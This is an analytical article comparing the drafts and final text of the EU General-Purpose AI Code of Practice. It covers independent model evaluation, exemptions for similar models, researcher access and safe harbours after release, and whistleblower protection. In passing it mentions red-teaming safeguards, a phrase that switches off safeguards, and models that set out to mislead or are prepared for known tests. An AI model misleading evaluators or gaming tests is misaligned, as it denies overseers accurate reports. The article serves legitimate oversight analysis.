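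The final text narrowed the work of outside assessors from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the third draft to model evaluations alone. An evaluation measures what a model can do and, under Appendix 3.3, how well its safeguards withstand attack. A full risk assessment also covers how a capability could lead to harm, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the result is acceptable. The provider now carries out those steps. For example, an outside team might report the share of hacking tasks a model completes, but the provider alone decides how much risk that poses to hospitals or power grids.

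Another provision requires signatories to complete a full assessment, to which Appendix 3 applies, at least before they place a model on the market. A company that uses a new model only internally therefore need not bring in evaluators until it prepares for release, unless its own lighter checks lead it to run the full assessment sooner.

#### Who may test, and with what

An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. The chairs introduced this definition in the glossary of the third draft. Appendix 3.5 adds three qualifications: expertise in the particular risk together with experience testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if the evaluator needs access to them.

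As a shortcut, the drafts had also let providers choose any assessor recognised by the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues left this option out of Appendix 3.5. The omission protects providers from a regulator that might approve only a few testers, but it also leaves them without an official list to choose from, and evaluators without official approval to show to a doubtful company. Soder and Oueslati had asked for the AI Office to accredit assessors.

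Appendix 3.4 applies the same standards of expertise and support to internal and external teams. Its indications of expertise are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, the design of a well-known evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Microsoft had objected to such formal criteria. The chairs kept them but called them "indicative", whereas the third draft had required several members of each team to meet at least one.

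Evaluation teams are entitled to:

- adequate access to the model, which can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the instructions the company gives the model, training data and earlier test results;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which 20 business days is appropriate in most cases;
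- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including help with finding bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

The version with few safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer questions about explosives may still be able to answer them. Testers who see only the refusals cannot tell what a user could obtain by getting round the safeguard. The last item deals with a similar problem, since a software error can also produce a misleadingly low score.

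Each item is qualified by "adequate" or "appropriate", and the signatory decides first what that means. The signatory may also restrict access to protect the model against theft. Still, these requirements are far more specific than the first draft's "sufficient" testing. A signatory that gave its evaluators three days would have to explain why its case differed so much from the example. Signatories also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which stops signatories from preparing a model for questions it has already seen.

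A company without an evaluator might need about eight weeks, four for the public call and four for the tests, which is a real delay in this industry. But it can search for an evaluator while it is still training the model, and it can keep the same one for later models, so only the four weeks of testing are unavoidable.

#### What the AI Office learns

In the Model Report, the signatory tells the AI Office how the outside testing went. Under Measure 7.2, it explains how it decided to proceed, and whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision. Under Measure 7.3, it provides all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describes the access and resources it gave its internal and external teams. It can instead have the external evaluators send details of their own access directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder to describe a rushed test as a thorough one.

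The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these to check the signatory's interpretation of the results against what the model did. Five samples are too few to reveal a rare failure, but they may well show that a test was badly designed.

Measure 7.4 covers the evaluators' own reports. The signatory includes any that are available, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over whether to publish their findings. The AI Office may therefore get the full report, a link to it, or only the company's account of the results, depending partly on the contract between the company and the evaluator. (How much of the Model Report the public can see is a separate question.)

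### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The similarity exemption will probably apply more often than the one for a failed search, because companies release many variants of their models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced a related rule that let providers reuse an earlier risk analysis for a model derived from a safe one. The chairs warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical comments. They addressed the problem in Appendix 2 of the final text.

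The provider starts by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, the model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. Second, the provider must know enough about the model. The code assumes this if the model is the provider's own, or if the provider has all the necessary information about it, including its parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

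The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably materially increase the risk. The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover gaps in its information and errors in measurement.

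If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another reference or to complete the steps it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to take the new model off sale in the meantime.

The exception for models from before 10 July 2025 is the easiest part to criticise. It doesn't require that an outsider ever tested such a model, or that its provider judged its risks acceptable under the code. But these models had been in public use, some for years, and serious trouble would have given grounds to disqualify them. The exception also becomes less useful over time, because a company can't use a model from early 2025 to exempt a much more capable one from outside testing in late 2026. It could still exempt a small, cheap model that performs no better than the old one, but testing that model would probably be a poor use of scarce evaluators.

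The allowance for minor increases could cause more trouble in the long run. Suppose each new model is slightly more capable than the last, completes the assessment without outside testing, and then serves as the reference for the next. Each increase might be immaterial, even though the tenth model is materially more dangerous than the first. Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid such a chain. The AI Office could prevent it by asking providers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

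### One model under the four texts

A hypothetical company released a model in March 2025 and now wants to release a successor. The new model does clearly better than the old one on tests of hacking ability, but no better on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. No outsider tested the old model, and nothing has gone seriously wrong with it.

| Text | Outside testing for cyber risk | Outside testing for biological risk |
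|---|---|---|
| First draft | Yes, but of undefined extent | Yes, though the provider could argue for less |
| Second draft | Yes, unless the provider can show that the model adds no risk to those already on the EU market | No, if the provider has the evidence and the expertise |
| Third draft | Yes, from 2 November 2025 | Yes, because the higher cyber scores remove the exemption for the whole model |
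| Final text | Yes, unless the increase is minor and adds no material risk | No, if the other conditions of Appendix 2 hold |

From the second draft onwards, a provider could also go without outside testing after an unsuccessful search.

Under the second draft, if a competitor already sold a model in the EU that was equally good at hacking, a company could argue that its own model added nothing to the risk on the market, and so avoid outside testing for cyber risk as well. The final text rules this out in most cases, because the company would not know enough about the competitor's model to use it as a reference. On biological risk, the second draft could be stricter than the final text. It required a company without the classified information needed to judge that risk to bring in outsiders, however similar its models were. The final text has no such rule.

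The third draft is the most demanding for this company, and a provider could understandably call the result wasteful. The company would have to spend money and weeks of specialists' time on biological tests because of a better score in hacking. Judging each risk separately lets the company's evaluators focus on what has changed.

The argument for the third draft's approach is that abilities overlap. A model may have become better at hacking because it is better at planning long tasks and correcting its own mistakes, and the same improvement could help someone through a laboratory procedure. A lightweight biology benchmark made of exam questions would not detect that improvement. Appendix 2 partly covers this, because a provider that knows of such a difference has to consider it. But under the exemption, no outsider checks whether the provider has done so properly. The final text would be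 safer here if it required benchmarks that test practical work as well as knowledge.

The final text's commitment to outside testing before release is weaker than the third draft's and stronger than the second's. It is softer than the first draft's because it adds two exemptions and drops the review of the company's evidence, but it is much more precise about what a provider must do for each risk.

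### Outside review of the Framework and of release decisions

Testing a model shows how one product behaves, but some of the groups' concerns were about the company's rules, which the Framework sets out, and about who makes the final decision on a release.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said outside assessment "may" involve independent expert review of the Framework. Each company would also assess its own Framework once a year and present the result to its board. At higher levels of severity, the report on a model would include the results of an external review of the report's findings.

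In the second draft, the chairs encouraged signatories to have outsiders review the Framework and the Model Reports as a whole. They also suggested a positive assessment of the Framework by an external auditor as one possible KPI. But a company could still have its own staff do the assessment. The third draft had no KPIs, and providers only had to consider outside expertise "where already available" when they checked whether the Framework was adequate. The chairs wrote that many participants, particularly providers, had complained of too much paperwork for too little gain in safety.

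Under Measure 1.3 of the final text, signatories review their Framework at least every 12 months from a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. They must examine whether its rules are adequate and whether they have followed them, including any instances of non-compliance. The third draft did not require them to check their compliance, so the self-assessment became stricter. The measure no longer includes the outside reviewer suggested in the first draft. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation, so officials are the main outside readers with a full copy.

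The chairs treated computer security differently. The final text provides for security reviews by an independent external party, and any available reports from those reviews go into the Model Report. Companies have long hired outside firms to attack their networks, so the objection that nobody is qualified to do the reviews is much weaker here.

Under Measure 14.3 of the first draft, signatories would describe in their Framework when release decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. A reader could take this as a request for information, or as a sign that the chairs expected some releases to need official permission. In the second draft, the chairs clarified that signatories did not have to involve or obtain permission from anyone, and only had to be open about whether they did. The third draft kept this position.

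Under Measure 1.1 of the final version, signatories must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to proceed. A company can comply by writing that nobody outside has any influence. The final version therefore keeps the duty to disclose, but no version clearly offered an outside veto. The chairs may have been cautious because the AI Act does not require providers to get a licence before releasing a model. In Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

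### Are there enough evaluators?

Providers raised the shortage of qualified evaluators in every round, while Soder and Oueslati expected that a firm requirement would create the missing supply. Neither side gave a figure for how much testing the code would need.

In spring 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited a figure of about 25 models under the systemic-risk rules. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess. If every model needed outside tests for all four, there would be about 100 evaluations. At 20 business days each, they would take 2,000 working days, or about nine teams working full-time for a year. The similarity exemption would lower this rough estimate, while new models and additional risks would raise it. Even three times as much work would make for a small industry compared with financial auditing or medical device testing.

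The calculation does not account for differences in evaluators' expertise. Someone who can judge a model's hacking skill may know nothing about viruses. Companies also tend to release competing models within weeks of each other, so demand for evaluators comes in bursts. Researchers still disagree about what makes a good test for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Even an available team with the right credentials may therefore be unable to give a reliable answer on this risk.

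These are good reasons for the final text's exemption when a search fails, but weaker reasons for making outside testing voluntary, because a shortage in one field doesn't prevent tests in another. The greater danger is that the exemption rewards a half-hearted search. A company that advertises late, offers little money or demands strict secrecy is more likely to end up without an evaluator, and it then only has to allow for more uncertainty, by an amount the code doesn't specify. To keep the exemption rare, the AI Office will have to look at the terms the company offered as well as the number of days the call was open.

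Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support or resources to meet the requirement. For larger ones, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that outside assessors bring expertise and independent assurance even where the rules do not require them. Appendix 3.5 omits this statement.

### Would evaluators inside a company count as independent?

A company could also go further than hiring outsiders for a few weeks of tests. It could give the staff of an evaluation organisation lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's, and both sides could agree in advance which questions the evaluators would study. The company could also let the evaluators publish their findings, keeping the right to remove confidential details but not to block a report.

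Whether these evaluators would count as independent under the code depends on both halves of its definition. They would probably meet the second half, freedom from the provider's control in reaching conclusions. A redaction removes information without changing the verdict, although a verdict persuades fewer people when its evidence is blacked out. The agreed list of questions is more of a concern, because the definition does not cover who chooses the questions. An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions on the questions it is allowed to study and still have no findings on the others.

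The first half rules out financial, operational or management dependence. Everyone who tests an unreleased model relies on the company for access, including people who work inside its systems. If that counted as operational dependence, none of them could qualify, so the phrase must mean something narrower, such as relying on the company to keep the evaluator's organisation running. Financial dependence is a matter of how much of its income an evaluator gets from the company it examines, and the code sets no limit. A single paid contract probably isn't enough to make an evaluator dependent, but an organisation that would have to close without the company's money is plainly dependent on it.

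Even a fully independent resident team does not automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires tests of a particular model for particular risks before release. A team with an employee's access could run those tests and see more of the model than the code requires. It could also monitor whether the company follows its own Framework from day to day, which the final text doesn't require anyone outside the company to do. The chairs suggested a similar outside review in the first draft but later left it out.

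No measure in the code requires a company to grant such access, or to continue it once granted. Extending it to every covered company would also be difficult. If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters expected to be covered took in six resident evaluators, they would need 30 to 90 people in total, and those people could not move to another company after 20 days.

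## Access for outside researchers after a model is released

Before a release, a few teams test a model for a few weeks. Researchers at universities and non-profits want to keep studying it afterwards, for as long as they need and on questions they choose. Most can open an ordinary customer account, but much of their work breaks the terms of use.

Mistral AI, a French company on the European Commission's list of signatories, for example, forbids its customers to "try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters", according to *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, a record of the company's terms by the monitoring service ConductAtlas. Researchers have to do this to test whether the filters work, but ConductAtlas found no stated exception for authorised security research. Mistral may never have used the clause against a researcher, and it could give permission separately. But researchers who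 depend on a company's goodwill risk losing their accounts halfway through a project or receiving legal threats, and may well choose a safer topic.

A safe harbour is meant to remove that threat. It is a company's promise not to retaliate against people who test its model in good faith and follow agreed rules. The promise does not bind public prosecutors or other businesses that have built the model into their own products. Researchers also need access, because a safe harbour does not give them anything new to study, and some of the most useful tests require versions of a model that customers never see.

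### The first two drafts

Under Sub-Measure 17.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would "enable meaningful independent testing" after release, "as appropriate". The chairs suggested letting independent researchers and the AI Office study a model's risks and limitations, with sufficient access, resources and "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity". A company could have left out any of these, because they were only examples. The chairs also asked participants when research safe harbours were appropriate, so they had not yet decided to require them.

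Under Measure 16.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published five weeks after the first draft, providers of closed models would create a safe harbour for external assessors, including "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models". Providers would not restrict what assessors published, as long as the assessors followed a responsible disclosure framework, which normally means telling the company about a flaw before telling the public. A provider could also comply by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence, because anyone can then study it without permission.

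The chairs added six "potential" KPIs. Assessors would get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances, and could publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. The KPIs also included a safe harbour policy against "legal or financial consequences" for assessors who acted in good faith, a bug bounty programme, and the inclusion of all independent test results in the Model Report. These were only proposals, but the 30-day limit would have given researchers a specific deadline to cite when access was delayed.

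The chairs explained that "few respondents objected" to the measure in the first draft, so they had tried to clarify what a safe harbour might involve. This is weak evidence of support, because the first draft was so undemanding that providers had hardly any reason to object.

### The objection to "non-restrictive" access

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that the draft's call for "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice. The chairs had chosen the word badly. They clearly expected some restrictions, since they made access subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse, but providers couldn't tell which restrictions they were allowed to keep.

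The chairs dropped the phrase from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They explained that it was enough to give researchers access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Companies could also set criteria for applicants, with stricter ones for more sensitive versions of a model. After some participants complained about the paperwork of reporting every outside assessment, the chairs let companies consolidate the results in an updated Model Report.

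In other respects, Measure II.11.2 of the third draft was more demanding than the second draft, which had covered only deployed models. Each signatory would now run a research programme that also included versions without certain safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, or a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Researchers doing non-commercial work on systemic risks would get free API credits, which matters because a thorough test can take thousands of requests. The notice period before publication fell to at most 30 days.

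The 30-day deadline for granting access disappeared along with all the other KPIs, and the chairs put nothing in its place.

Microsoft still wanted the whole measure to be optional, as it wrote in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. One of its reasons, the shortage of expert assessors, is weaker here because a provider can keep selling its model while it looks for them. Security is a better objection, because someone planning an attack would want a version without safeguards.

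### What the final text requires

The chairs kept the measure binding. They moved it into Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, which means watching for new risks once a model is on sale. Signatories "will provide an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer;
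- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and its chains of thought where available.

The first item stops a company from giving researchers a weaker version than the one it sells. The second was new for testing after release, and it is a real gain. A researcher who sees only the answers can tell that a model gave a false one, but the reasoning may reveal whether the model was confused or set out to mislead. (It may not, because the written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer.)

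Under the final text, companies can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting everyone download the model's parameters. The third draft had provided for an API, which researchers can use from anywhere. Now a signatory could ask a researcher in Warsaw to travel to a secure room in another country. That is sensible for a version of the model without safeguards, but hard to justify for one that any customer can use at home.

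Evaluators no longer have to be doing non-commercial work to get free access, so a small testing firm could qualify as well as a university. However, they must be independent of the provider, and a signatory does not have to give them access to study a risk if its model counts as similarly safe or safer on that risk. The third draft had no such exemption after release. The exemption is a real loss because the provider itself judges whether its model meets that standard, and researchers working on the released version would be well placed to spot a wrong judgment.

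### Who decides how many evaluators are "adequate"?

The signatory first decides which applicants get access, using criteria that it writes and publishes. It may admit different numbers of people to each of the three kinds of access. The chairs set no minimum number and no deadline for answering applications. The AI Office can dispute the signatory's decision, but Measure 3.5 gives rejected applicants no appeal.

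The AI Office could argue that outside researchers must cover every systemic risk a signatory identifies, because the chapter makes post-market monitoring part of the required analysis of each one. A company that admitted two hacking specialists but nobody who understood biology would struggle to call that adequate. If it had one competent team for each risk, though, the office would have little in the text to show that it needed a second team for any of them.

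No draft guaranteed researchers access. But the second draft's 30-day KPI applied to any independent assessor who made a formal request, and the third draft's programme had entry criteria but no limit on numbers, so a researcher who met the criteria could reasonably have expected a place. Under the final text, a company can reject applicants who meet its criteria, for example by accepting only three out of fifty.

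Companies have good reasons to limit access to a model without safeguards, since they have to vet each person and every additional account could be stolen. These reasons hardly apply to the version on sale, so a signatory could give many more researchers access to it at little extra risk. Measure 3.5 permits this but does not require it.

### The safe harbour and its conditions

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Suing them would be legal retaliation, and closing their accounts would be technical retaliation. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

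1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
2. do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and, if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows;
3. do not deliberately use their access for anything that significantly endangers public safety and security;
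4. do not threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain with what they have found (disclosure on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat);
5. follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The third condition is new, and the others follow the third draft fairly closely. The new condition could worry researchers who study biological weapons. Suppose one asks a model for dangerous laboratory instructions to see whether it refuses, and the model provides them. Keeping the instructions in a secure file poses little risk, but posting them online might pose a great deal. The company would be the first to judge the many cases in between.

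The fifth condition gives the company the most influence, because the company writes the procedure. The chairs set one minimum requirement for that procedure, which is that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer period is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

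Thirty business days is about six weeks, so the limit is longer than the third draft's 30 days and shorter than the 60 days in the second draft's KPI. Some delay is reasonable. If a researcher finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, the company needs time to fix the fault before thousands of people try it. But the exception is now looser, because an increase in systemic risk is only an example of a ground for a longer wait, while in the third draft it was the only ground. The longer wait also has no maximum, so a company that cannot fix a fault might try to delay its publication for as long as it sells the model.

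The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has admitted under the measure, so it probably doesn't protect everyone who finds a flaw. Someone who applied unsuccessfully and then found a flaw through an ordinary paid account would have to rely on the company's usual terms. A bug bounty could fill this gap. The second draft encouraged signatories to set one up, but the final text mentions it only as one example of how a company might monitor its model.

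Evaluators also lost some privacy. Under the third draft, signatories could not store and analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without express permission. The final text lets them store and analyse evaluation results to assess and reduce systemic risk, and requires permission only to train a model on the test runs. A company might therefore fix a fault before the researcher finishes documenting it. Users would benefit, but other researchers would find it harder to check the published result.

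| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Independent researchers, as an example | External assessors | Assessors who meet published criteria | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, chosen by published criteria |
| Versions | Not specified | Deployed model | Deployed model and versions without certain safeguards | Most capable version on sale, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
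| Free of charge | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, for non-commercial research | Yes |
| Deadline for granting access | None | 30 days (potential KPI) | None | None |
| Notice or delay before publication | Not specified | 60 days (potential KPI) | At most 30 days, with an exception | At most 30 business days, with a wider exception |

### What signatories had done by late 2026

Signatories have to publish their selection criteria, so this part of the measure should be easy to check. Yet in early December 2026, no criteria published by a signatory under Measure 3.5 were easy to find. This does not prove a breach. Google, Microsoft or Amazon, for example, may have put theirs on a page for developers that few outsiders read, though criteria are of little use if potential applicants cannot find them.

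OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public summary of its Framework under the code. It provides that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, but sets out no criteria for applicants, no programme of free access and no safe harbour for researchers. It mentions vulnerability disclosure programmes, but as computer security measures. OpenAI could still comply by publishing its criteria elsewhere, since Measure 3.5 does not specify where they must appear, but the Framework would have been an obvious place. Six months earlier, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had released a public-domain sample framework with a section on independent external evaluators under post-market monitoring.

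Companies can give outsiders deeper access when they want to. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of areas including hacking, deception and laboratory planning, and gave the testers secure access to early versions of the model. But this testing took place before release and in partnership with the company, so it does not help researchers who want to apply for access after release to pursue their own ideas.

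There is no well-known dispute over a refused application, a closed account or a delayed publication under Measure 3.5 either. This may mean that the arrangements work, or that hardly anyone has tried to use them. Researchers may not know the programmes exist, and those whose applications fail may switch to a model with public parameters. The AI Office could find out by asking each signatory how many people have applied, how many it admitted, and how long applicants waited for an answer.

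## Protection for employees who report risks

A company's employees may know things it doesn't show outside researchers, such as which safety tests went badly or whether managers ignored a warning, but they risk their jobs if they tell anyone. Civil society groups wanted the code to reduce that risk. Every draft had a separate provision on it, but the final text does not.

### What EU law already protected

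The EU has a general law on whistleblowing, Directive (EU) 2019/1937. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies, wrote a guide to it for people in the AI industry. They explain that an employer may not dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise punish someone for reporting a breach of EU law in the fields the Directive covers. If a worker suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that the two are unrelated. The remedies include reinstatement and full back pay. Contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff have the same protection.

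A worker can report inside the company, to a national authority, or to both at once. Companies with 50 or more employees must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive only protects people who go public in certain cases, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and shows a breach, but does not have to be right.

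Article 87 of the AI Act adds the Act to the fields the Directive covers, but it took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties of general-purpose AI providers began. During that year, an employee who reported a breach of the Act could count on protection only if the same facts also fell under a field already covered, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI argued that the Directive covered the Act from the start because the Act is itself a product safety law, but few employees would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

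Two gaps remain. The first is that the Directive protects reports of breaches, and a serious risk may not involve one. Suppose an engineer believes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company has done the required tests, recorded the results and concluded in good faith that the risk is acceptable. The engineer may be right about the danger even though the company has broken no rule. Article 55 narrows this gap because it requires providers, in very general terms, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a badly controlled risk will often suggest a breach. The Directive also covers attempts to get round the purpose of a rule. Koivula and Koch were less sure about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, where an early warning could be most valuable.

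The other gap is geographical, because the Directive does not normally protect someone who works in California under a Californian contract, even if the model is on sale throughout the EU. Many of the people who build the most capable models work in the United States. Protection is also uneven inside the EU. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states had to improve their national versions of the Directive, including the rules against retaliation.

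A voluntary code could help with both gaps, because a company can promise not to punish staff for reports the law doesn't protect, and can make that promise in every country.

### The first two drafts

Measure 19 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to whistleblowing channels and "appropriate whistleblowing protections" for "covered persons and activities". The chairs did not define any of these terms, but they printed Article 87 above the measure, so they probably meant the people and reports that the Directive covers. The one concrete duty was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints, if it was operational. The AI Office opened the mailbox a year later.

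The chairs also asked which parts of the Directive the code should highlight or clarify, and whether further measures might help with systemic risk. The second question mattered more because it allowed for protection beyond the Directive.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mostly dealt with the Directive itself. The chairs explained that a "variety of stakeholders" wanted the code to repeat its most important obligations. Under Commitment 18, signatories with more than 50 employees would provide:

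- secure and confidential internal channels for written and oral reports;
- an impartial person or department to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months;
- proper records that respect confidentiality and data protection;
- clear information about how to report inside and outside the company;
- protection from all forms of retaliation.

Companies would also tell their staff about the AI Office mailbox, if there was one. The chairs encouraged smaller companies to adopt a reduced version. Little of this was new for a company with staff in the EU, and it did not protect an engineer who reported a risk when the employer had broken no rule.

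The six "potential" KPIs went further than the commitment. They included a written policy that let employees report anonymously, awareness campaigns at least once a year, and an anonymous channel "specifically for concerns related to" models with systemic risk. A "concern" is broader than a breach, so the engineer could have used that channel. Companies would also have documented the AI-related reports they received, sorted by type, and the time they took to respond. With those records, the AI Office could have noticed, for example, that a company had received a dozen complaints about rushed safety tests and taken months to respond.

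There is little public sign that companies fought this commitment. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential paper from a group of model providers that later appeared in the German lobbying register, objects to many of the second draft's governance rules but does not list Commitment 18 among them. The providers did want Commitment 20, on documentation, removed because they said it duplicated paperwork. Removing it would also have ended a duty to keep evidence of a whistleblower policy. They may have left Commitment 18 alone because the Directive already bound them to most of it. The paper gives only the providers' shared views, so individual companies may have objected elsewhere.

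### Did the third draft strip protections back?

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs changed the commitment's title from "Whistleblowing protections" to "Non-retaliation protections" and cut its text to one sentence. Under Commitment II.13, signatories would commit not to retaliate against "any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities. They would also commit to telling workers at least once a year about the AI Office mailbox, if one existed.

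The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the protections had been "seemingly stripped back" since the first draft. This is true of reporting inside the company. Both earlier drafts had committed signatories to whistleblowing channels, but Commitment II.13 covered only reports to authorities, so an employee who first raised a problem with a manager, as most people would, could not rely on it. The commitment also no longer included deadlines for answering reports, and the anonymous channel was removed along with the rest of the KPIs.

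But the new sentence was wider than the old commitments. It covered information about systemic risks even if no one had broken the law, and it applied to any worker at any signatory, regardless of how many people the signatory employed or what contract the worker had. A researcher in San Francisco who warned the AI Office about a dangerous capability would have had a clear promise of protection for the first time.

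The effect of the change therefore depended on where somebody worked, so the Institute was right to qualify its claim with "seemingly". An employee in Paris lost little, because the Directive still required internal channels and deadlines. Someone in California, who had never had those rights under EU law, gained a promise that the Directive did not contain.

### The final text: an example of a healthy risk culture

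*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has no separate commitment on whistleblowing. It moves the subject to Measure 8.3, part of the commitment on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under that measure, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate steps so that the people who manage systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way.

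These duties are binding. The text then lists seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, joined by "and/or". In one, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. In another, staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. The sixth is that the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. The seventh is that it does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks.

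The list does not include the AI Office mailbox. Telling staff about it was the first draft's only concrete duty on employee reporting, and the next two drafts kept that duty although the mailbox did not yet exist. The chairs dropped the duty from the final text in July 2025, and the AI Office opened its reporting tool that November.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
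| Internal reporting channels | Yes | Yes, with deadlines | Not in the commitment | Example only |
| Protection from retaliation | "Appropriate" protections | As the Directive requires | Yes, for reports to authorities | Example only |
| What workers may report | Not defined | Breaches the Directive covers | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Telling staff about the AI Office mailbox | Yes, if it exists | Yes, if it exists | Every year, if it exists | No |
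| Telling staff about the company's own policy | Not specified | Yes | Not in the commitment | Example only |

#### What the non-retaliation example covers

The seventh example is more generous than the law in several respects. It rules out retaliation "in any form", including dismissal, poor performance reviews and legal action, so a company would be retaliating if it sued a former employee for breaching a confidentiality agreement by disclosing a systemic risk. The example covers "any person" who learned the information while doing work for the signatory, including contractors and former workers.

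It is less clear whom that person may tell. The example protects anyone "publishing or providing information" of this kind "to competent authorities". If "to competent authorities" applies only to "providing", a worker who posts a warning online has the same protection as one who writes to the AI Office. This is the more natural reading, because nobody publishes information to an authority, but it would go well beyond the Directive, which protects public disclosure only under certain conditions. A company could argue that the chairs were unlikely to have created so broad a right in half a sentence, and that the worker must go to an authority whether publishing or providing the information. Neither reading covers a worker who tells only a manager, although the example about internal channels partly does.

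The information must concern "systemic risks stemming from their models". As in the third draft, nobody needs to have broken the law, so the example would cover the engineer worried about biological weapons. It would not cover an employee who reports that the company ignores its copyright policy, but the Directive would, because the AI Act requires such a policy.

Finally, the person must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true, a condition the third draft's commitment did not include. The condition is fair because it denies protection to people who spread claims they know to be false. It is also easier to meet than the Directive's test, since the engineer has to believe the test results are real but does not have to decide whether they amount to a breach of Article 55.

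#### Does an example bind a signatory?

Read literally, the words "examples" and "and/or" mean that a company can claim a healthy risk culture without a whistleblower policy if its leadership explains the Framework to staff and surveys show that people feel free to object. The chairs could have written "signatories will not retaliate", and they very nearly did in the third draft.

The AI Office would have a case against a company that actually retaliated. The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is binding, and under a recital, all measures should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A company that dismissed a researcher for warning the authorities would struggle to show that its culture was healthy, whatever its surveys showed. The non-retaliation example therefore has some force in a flagrant case. The example about informing staff has much less,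 because a missing policy proves little if the other signs are good.

Even if the AI Office won its case, the researcher would not get the job back, because the office enforces the code against companies. The Directive gives workers rights of their own, including the reversed burden of proof. The recitals of the final text leave those rights intact by stating that Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to any obligations arising from" the Directive. The people who lost most from the change are therefore those the Directive does not cover.

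### Was it worth repeating the Directive?

The case against repeating the Directive in the code is fairly strong. Companies must obey the Directive whether or not they sign a code, and an incomplete summary can mislead. For example, the second draft's commitment applied to companies with "more than 50 employees", while the Directive requires companies with 50 or more to set up reporting channels. Courts and national authorities already deal with retaliation, and the AI Office has no particular expertise in employment disputes. The chairs also could not extend the law, and a company could object that a promise to protect reports of lawful conduct would do so.

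However, the code was due to be in use a year before Article 87 took effect, so a firm commitment in the code would have covered the months when workers had the least protection. The AI Office can also question a signatory directly about a commitment, but it relies on national authorities and courts to apply the Directive, and some member states have applied it badly.

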